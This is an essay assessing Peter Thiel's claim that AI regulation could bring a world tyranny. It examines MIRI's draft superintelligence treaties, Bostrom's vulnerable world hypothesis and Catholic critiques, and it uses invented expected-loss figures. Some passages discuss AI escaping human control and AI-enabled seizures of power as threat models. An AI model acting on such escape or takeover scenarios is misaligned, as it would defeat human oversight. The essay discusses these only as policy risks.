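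The argument can be made in secular terms. Governments gain powers in emergencies and often keep them. If a technology could kill everyone, the emergency would be worldwide and would last as long as people knew how to build the technology. If one government held emergency powers over the whole world, its subjects could not flee to another country and no rival state could defeat it. Anyone who proposes global controls should therefore count the risk of permanent tyranny against them.

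The economist Bryan Caplan made a large part of this case in 2008, in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of a book on global catastrophes that Nick Bostrom co-edited. Caplan noted that past totalitarian regimes softened when new leaders lost faith in the system, partly because they could see freer and richer countries abroad. A world state would remove that comparison. He guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. His guess was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not shrink, and 25% if it shrank to one. People who study existential risk were therefore discussing this danger long before Thiel's lectures.

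Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, shares much of Thiel's concern about concentrated power but does not treat safety advocates as agents of it. Her 2025 essay "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI" borrows Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, in which people learn by open-ended trial and error, and stasis, in which a central authority tries to control the outcome. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but she worries that some popular safety proposals would leave the technology in very few hands. She wants protections that preserve competition and experiment.

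### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing, and an international agreement would cut it to 4% but create a chance *t* of lasting tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and the tyranny as a loss of *r*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.10, and the agreement has an expected loss of 0.04 + *t* × *r*. The agreement is therefore the better choice when *t* is below 0.06 ÷ *r*.

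If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, the agreement is worth having as long as the chance of tyranny stays below 6%. If tyranny is half as bad, the limit rises to 12%, and if it is twice as bad, the limit falls to 3%. Someone who thinks people might eventually overthrow a tyranny, while extinction is final, will choose a low value of *r*. Thiel has reason to choose a high one, since in the biblical order of events the world state ends in Armageddon anyway.

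A choice between doing nothing and creating a world authority leaves out the options in between. The table adds one of them, a narrower treaty, again with invented figures, and multiplies the expected losses by 100 to make them easier to read.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Expected loss if equally bad | Expected loss if tyranny is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
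| World authority | 4% | 5% | 9 | 14 |
| Narrow treaty | 6% | 0.5% | 6.5 | 7 |

The narrow treaty prevents fewer catastrophes than the world authority but has the better result in both columns. The world authority does better only if tyranny is less than about 44% as bad as the catastrophe.

Caplan guesses that the chance of tyranny is 25% under a single world state and 0.1% if countries remain independent. On those numbers, a world state would be worth having only if tyranny were less than about a quarter as bad as the catastrophe, while an agreement among independent countries would be worth having even if tyranny were fifty times as bad.

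The example also assumes that doing nothing carries no risk of tyranny, which favors Thiel's argument. A government or company with the most powerful AI might seize control without any treaty. If the chance of that were 3%, and the agreement removed it, the 6% limit would rise to 9%. But Thiel would also want to count lost growth against the agreement.

### From regulation to world government

Robinson put a version of the "in between" objection to Thiel, citing the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who supports larger-scale government as long as it rests on Christian ethics and leaves each problem to the smallest body that can solve it. Thiel replied that unchecked power corrupts, and that nuclear weapons and the climate would have to be controlled at the highest level of government. He is probably right that some decisions would have to be global. But the body making them wouldn't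 necessarily take over taxes, courts and armies as well, and countries that keep their own armies can leave a treaty.

Thiel is open to agreements of this kind on trade. He told Robinson that there should perhaps be trade treaties, but that they should be negotiated by people who do not believe in free trade, because sceptics pay attention to the details. Governments could apply the same advice to AI by sending negotiators who fear a world state.

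Whether a limited treaty could work depends on how much control is needed. If one person with a laptop could build an AI that kills everyone, a treaty that countries can leave would not be enough, and Thiel's remark about keystrokes would be close to the truth. If dangerous systems need enormous data centres, inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings without monitoring everyone's computer. Cheaper training methods would make the first case more likely, so a limited treaty could become less effective over time.

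### How big is AI?

In October 2024 Thiel told Robinson that AI was "on par with the Internet in the late 90s", and he gave Douthat the same estimate in June 2025. He wasn't sure AI would be enough to end the stagnation, but he told Douthat that without it not much was going on. This helps explain his hostility to restrictions, which threaten the one field where he still sees progress.

The estimate now looks much too low as a measure of ability. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Thiel has a partial defence, because he judges technology by living standards and suggested to Douthat that a lack of intelligence may not be what holds society back. If so, a brilliant machine might run into the same obstacles as brilliant people. But an AI can become dangerous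 before it makes anyone richer, so this defence does little to show that the risk in his first premise is smaller.

More capable AI also makes the third premise more plausible, which is awkward for Thiel. A state that records every keystroke needs someone to read them all, and AI could do that cheaply. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (2025), a partly sympathetic response, argues that AI could centralise power as easily as it could protect people from centralisation, so it would be a mistake to reject excessive caution and then accelerate indiscriminately. A government can get the tools for total surveillance from an unregulated AI industry as well as from a world regulator.

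### Palantir and Thiel's own interests

Douthat raised this problem when he asked Thiel about Palantir. In the exchange quoted by The Nerd Reich, Thiel answered that there were many different scenarios and "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing". Douthat said he didn't think so either. Thiel's answer was about his intentions, but Douthat had asked about an accidental result.

Thiel was more candid in the leaked lectures, where he said companies like PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted". He could argue that surveillance software helps a free country defend itself against a would-be world empire. But he also thinks the United States could become that empire, and Palantir cannot control how a future government uses the software it has bought.

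Other critics focus on what Thiel stands to gain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, argues that light regulation benefits both Palantir and the AI companies close to Thiel, and Arc sums up his Antichrist as "anyone who opposes people like Peter Thiel". The leaked lectures add to this concern about self-interest by including the complaint that "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money". Thiel could still be right, and Caplan reached a similar worry about world government by a separate route. But Thiel's interests are a reason to discount his sense of how likely the danger is, especially as he offers no estimate that others could check.

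Lichtenberg's other, more serious objection is that if the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular AI rule in good faith. The secular version of the argument avoids this problem, because two people can disagree about the chance of tyranny and still discuss how to lower it.

Fear of the Antichrist can also become a route to power. The Nerd Reich pointed out that Thiel warns against people who talk about Armageddon "nonstop" but talks about it constantly himself. In a better example, from Reason's account of the leaked lectures, Thiel spoke approvingly of the old anti-communism, under which people could do "some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". The same reasoning would excuse almost anything done to prevent a future world state, and according to Thiel's own theory, frightened people accept such excuses.

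Thiel has not asked for emergency powers or proposed a programme. When Robinson asked whether he was calling for support for candidates who put America first, he answered that the first step was to think very hard. In San Francisco, according to Reason, he declined to give a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told his listeners that the choices were theirs. This restraint makes his argument less dangerous than it might be, but it also leaves his listeners without a way to tell an acceptable AI treaty from the beginnings of a world state.

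## Whom does Thiel accuse, and do they want what Thiel says they want?

Thiel has never said who the Antichrist is. In the leaked San Francisco lectures he ruled out several famous people and gave examples of the type he has in mind. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), which summarises the Washington Post's recordings, he said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lack the charisma, and that Bill Gates is a "very, very awful person" but could not fill the role. In the transcripts obtained by The Nerd Reich, he expects "a youthful conqueror" because Christ died at about 33, though he joked that 66 may be the new 33.

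Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom are too old by that test, so Thiel calls them "legionnaires" instead. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, quotes the sentence without the bracketed words in Reason's version. Thiel makes the same charge against both men and Greta Thunberg, that they want a world government to stop science. Readers can check this charge against what the three have published.

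### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Thiel said this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He said that in the seventeenth or eighteenth century it would have been a Dr Strangelove, a scientist doing evil experiments.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He turned to safety when he concluded that such a machine would not be kind by default. Thiel began funding the institute in 2005, according to a book on OpenAI that Gizmodo quotes. The following year, he and Yudkowsky created the Singularity Summit at Stanford with the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

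Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty that stops anyone from building one. The book's website has a draft of such a treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and MIRI's governance researchers published another in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes through the second draft article by article.

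National governments would sign both agreements. MIRI's version begins with the United States and China, which would run an Executive Council and each have a veto. Other countries could join later. The website's version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, the other ten would rotate, and a simple majority would decide most questions. This gives the international body more independence from any one government than MIRI's draft does.

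Inspectors would mainly watch computer chips. Both drafts require governments to monitor any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's draft also limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² operations and could not exceed 10²⁴, or 10²³ when further training an existing model. By 2025 developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. The treaty would forbid training new models with that much computation, including any on the scale of GPT-4.

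The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster running at full speed would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. But it could reach the lower limit, for further training of an existing model, in about ten weeks, so small clusters are a weak point. Even so, an ordinary home computer has only a fraction of one H100's capacity, and neither draft resembles Thiel's picture of a state that records every keystroke.

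Enforcement starts with inspections and national agencies, then moves to sanctions. As a last resort, MIRI's draft lets countries use "targeted cyber or military action" against a facility developing superintelligence. The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Yudkowsky had written in Time in 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

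Neither draft treaty requires a world state. The signatories would keep their own armies, courts and taxes, and MIRI's draft lets a country withdraw with twelve months' notice. But Thiel defines the one-world state as one that nobody can escape, and no country could escape the ban on pursuing superintelligence. A withdrawing country would have to show that it could no longer pursue superintelligence, and after leaving it could still face sanctions or attack if it tried. Under the website's draft, even countries that never signed would have no right to own large numbers of AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would defend this as the point of the treaty, since a single superintelligence built anywhere would defeat its purpose.

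The charge that they want to stop "all science" is false. MIRI's draft permits AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, but restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with calling them Luddites.

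Thiel has a better case against the details. The head of the new agency, acting alone, could tighten the limits for thirty days, and in the website's draft this power extends to the boundaries of forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce such a ban, deliberately leaves those boundaries open. Someone who fears emergency powers would want the boundaries settled before anyone signs.

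The inspections may also have to become more intrusive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the full version of MIRI's proposal, explains that detecting the training of a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. This difficulty mattered less in August 2025, because existing systems did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence, but AI systems have since become far better at research.

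In his reply to the Washington Post, Yudkowsky said that, as he understood it, authorities in several denominations did not consider Thiel's identification of AI regulation with the Antichrist "compatible with conventional Christian belief". He didn't name the authorities. He also didn't address whether he wants world government, so the evidence on that has to come from his treaty.

### Nick Bostrom

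Of the three people Thiel names, Bostrom wrote the text that best fits the accusation. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass. A small fraction of people would have used such a bomb, and cities would not have survived.

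Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually draw a "black ball", a technology that will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, there is no effective way to resolve serious disputes between states, and people's motives vary so much that someone will always be willing to cause harm.

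The protection needed depends on the type of black ball. To stop the home-made bomb, a country would need preventive policing good enough to catch almost every attempt. Bostrom's example is a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers. If a technology tempted states to strike first, global governance would have to be strong enough to restrain them.

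Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He says it gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, but that other reasons may outweigh this one. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also warns that building the system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", even if its builders never intend to use it that way.

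These warnings are close to Thiel's own. Bostrom treats global governance as one possible answer to some dangers, and a reader may reasonably find the freedom tag alarming. But he sets out a trade-off, and Thiel reports only one side of it. Bostrom also doesn't want to stop science. He thinks a general halt to technology would be unrealistic and very harmful, and prefers to slow dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI.

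### Greta Thunberg and Marc Andreessen

Thiel has repeatedly used Thunberg as an example, as Fortune notes. He told Ross Douthat on the record that today's Antichrist would more likely resemble her than Dr Strangelove. Thunberg campaigns for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. She told the US Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists, and in 2022 she said it would be a mistake for Germany to close working nuclear plants if that meant burning more coal. Large emissions cuts could slow growth, and that is a fair reason for Thiel to oppose her. But she isn't campaigning for a world government, and she has dismissed promises made at UN climate summits as "blah, blah, blah".

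Michaelson also lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among Thiel's candidates, while other reports say that Thiel ruled Andreessen out. The other reports are far more likely to be right. Thiel names only Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom in the lecture passages that Michaelson quotes. Andreessen also opposes what Thiel fears. His 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas it calls enemies of progress.

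### Effective altruists and the AI companies

Thiel has said on the record that the Antichrist is comparable to an effective altruist. His Nashville remark that effective altruism has brainwashed many AI workers comes from the leaked recordings, which Tuddenham cites from Politico. He is also suspicious of organised philanthropy in general. Newser, citing Reuters, reports that he urged Elon Musk to abandon a pledge to give away most of his fortune, arguing that the money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates.

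The comparison with the Antichrist relies on a weak inference. Even if a future tyrant would promise to make AI safe, it would not follow that people who want AI to be safe are helping a tyrant, just as a tyrant's promise to end hunger would not count against food banks. Thiel would need to show that the particular proposals of the people he accuses concentrate power.

Some would, but effective altruists have also written about that danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement, counts both extinction and an unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes. Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research group Forethought published a long report in 2025 on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They worried mainly about company executives and heads of state, who might use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every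 ruler now needs. Thiel could fairly complain that the movement has spent much less on this problem than on preventing AI from escaping human control.

The remark about brainwashing is also hard to reconcile with the picture of people who want to stop science, because many of those he describes are building AI. Their employers have begun to share their concern about the speed of AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow how quickly models gain new capabilities, so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, Thiel's former colleague at PayPal, publicly backed the call.

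A slowdown agreed among companies would leave power with those companies and might protect the leading ones from new rivals, so its terms deserve scrutiny. But it would not involve a world government. Most other current proposals are also far from one, since they ask companies or national governments to act. MIRI's proposed treaty goes much further than most, but even MIRI does not expect countries to adopt it immediately. MIRI suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then set up secure channels between their officials.

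### The Church and the Rome lectures

Thiel's lectures in Rome in March 2026 drew a different group of critics. On the eve of the series, Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on AI, published an essay in whose title he asked whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* quotes the essay's central charge, that Thiel's career is "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus". Benanti means that Thiel takes three Western values (competition, technology and the individual) so far that they undermine democratic life. His example is Thiel's early investment in Facebook, which he regards as a machine for making money from the imitative desire that René Girard warned about.

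The Italian bishops' newspaper, Avvenire, was equally hostile. It claimed that Thiel would replace democracy with a "superplutocracy", an elite of the very rich who would guard humanity against the Antichrist (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*). Thiel has not proposed such a government, so Avvenire is inferring this from his ideas.

The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro concedes more to Thiel. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Spadaro (2026) reports that Thiel considered a global war unlikely and a just peace possible, but an "unjust peace" most likely. Spadaro agrees that technology could become an instrument of total control and that a peace can conceal injustice, but objects that Thiel turns this warning into distrust of every international institution. He adds that faster technological development and competition between great powers, which Thiel favours, would make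 the outcome Thiel fears more likely.

Spadaro seems to misread Thiel when he says that Thiel identifies the *katechon*, or restrainer, with the bureaucracy that holds back technology. In Thiel's interviews, the *katechon* holds back the world state. Spadaro's religious objection does not depend on this reading. He says that Thiel's scheme has no place for prayer or for Christ as a living presence, and that the poor appear in it only as a side effect to be compensated later.

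The National Catholic Reporter, citing the Associated Press, says that the Catholic universities first linked to the lectures later denied any official involvement. One was the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas, where Pope Leo XIV studied, according to Chua-Eoan's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (2026). Bove says the organisers were the Vincenzo Gioberti Cultural Association, which has ties to Italy's far right, and the Cluny Institute, which is housed within the Catholic University of America.

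Thiel answered the heresy charge in July, at the start of "The Pope and the Antichrist" in First Things. He joked about a priest who had not attended and who wondered about burning Thiel. He also correctly noted that the alleged heresy was political, and wrote that he had hoped, "even as a Protestant, to be more Catholic than the average Catholic". With the joke, Thiel responded to Benanti's title but not to his claim about democracy.

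### Pope Leo's encyclical and the Nashville accusations

Pope Leo published his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, in May 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* is a book-length work on protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (Faggioli, 2026) quotes the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who describes the encyclical as a work about human dignity and how AI "uplifts that dignity or how it might impair it". Leo asks governments to regulate AI and has urged companies to build strong ethical limits into their models. In July, more than 200 people met at the Vatican for a gathering inspired by the encyclical, where a group of Nobel laureates signed a declaration on peace, AI and nuclear weapons.

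At the Aspen Ideas Festival on 30 June, Thiel said that Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". He argued that American policymakers might listen to the encyclical while China's leaders would ignore it, so it would slow only one side in the race. The audience laughed. Massimo Faggioli, a church historian, thought the remark reflected a wartime mentality in which anyone who isn't helping must be working for the enemy. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told the National Catholic Reporter that the remarks seemed "designed more to provoke than engage".

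Thiel's point about the race is reasonable, but it conflicts with his fear of a world state. When rules bind only the Americans, the obvious remedy is an agreement that also binds the Chinese, which is the kind of international control he warns against. If he objects to national rules because China won't follow them, and to international rules because nobody could escape them, it is hard to see what regulation he could accept. Two weeks later in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI. Faggioli says Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere.

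The Church has a history of favouring stronger global institutions. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII called for a public authority able to act worldwide. In a message for 2024, Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI. Benedict XVI, whom Thiel admires for his private fears about the Antichrist, wrote in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) that a "true world political authority" was urgently needed. Benedict wanted law to limit this authority and local bodies to keep their own responsibilities, but his proposal is still closer to an explicit request for world government than anything Thiel quotes from Yudkowsky. Thiel and Wolfe's essay on Benedict does not mention it.

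Thiel also worries about the papacy. In the leaked San Francisco lectures, according to Reason, he said JD Vance was "too close to the Pope" and he hoped the two would quarrel more. He fears that caesaropapism, the union of religious and political authority in one ruler, could be another form of the one-world state.

In Nashville, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Leo of exploiting AI's unpopularity, and he gave each a motive. He said that Obama knows the Democrats have no ideas but "can at least oppose AI", and that Leo needed a popular subject to "distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals".

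Tuddenham reports that Obama urged Democrats to develop a clear plan for AI, to prepare a framework for public discussion if they won back the House, and to make AI central to the 2028 presidential campaign. An ambitious politician might pursue these modest proposals to win votes, but none of them involves a world authority.

The accusation against Leo fits the dates badly. The Vatican had been working on the ethics of AI since at least 2020, and Francis spoke to G7 leaders about it in 2024. Two days after his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution with an encyclical on workers' rights, and the new pope thought AI called for a similar response.
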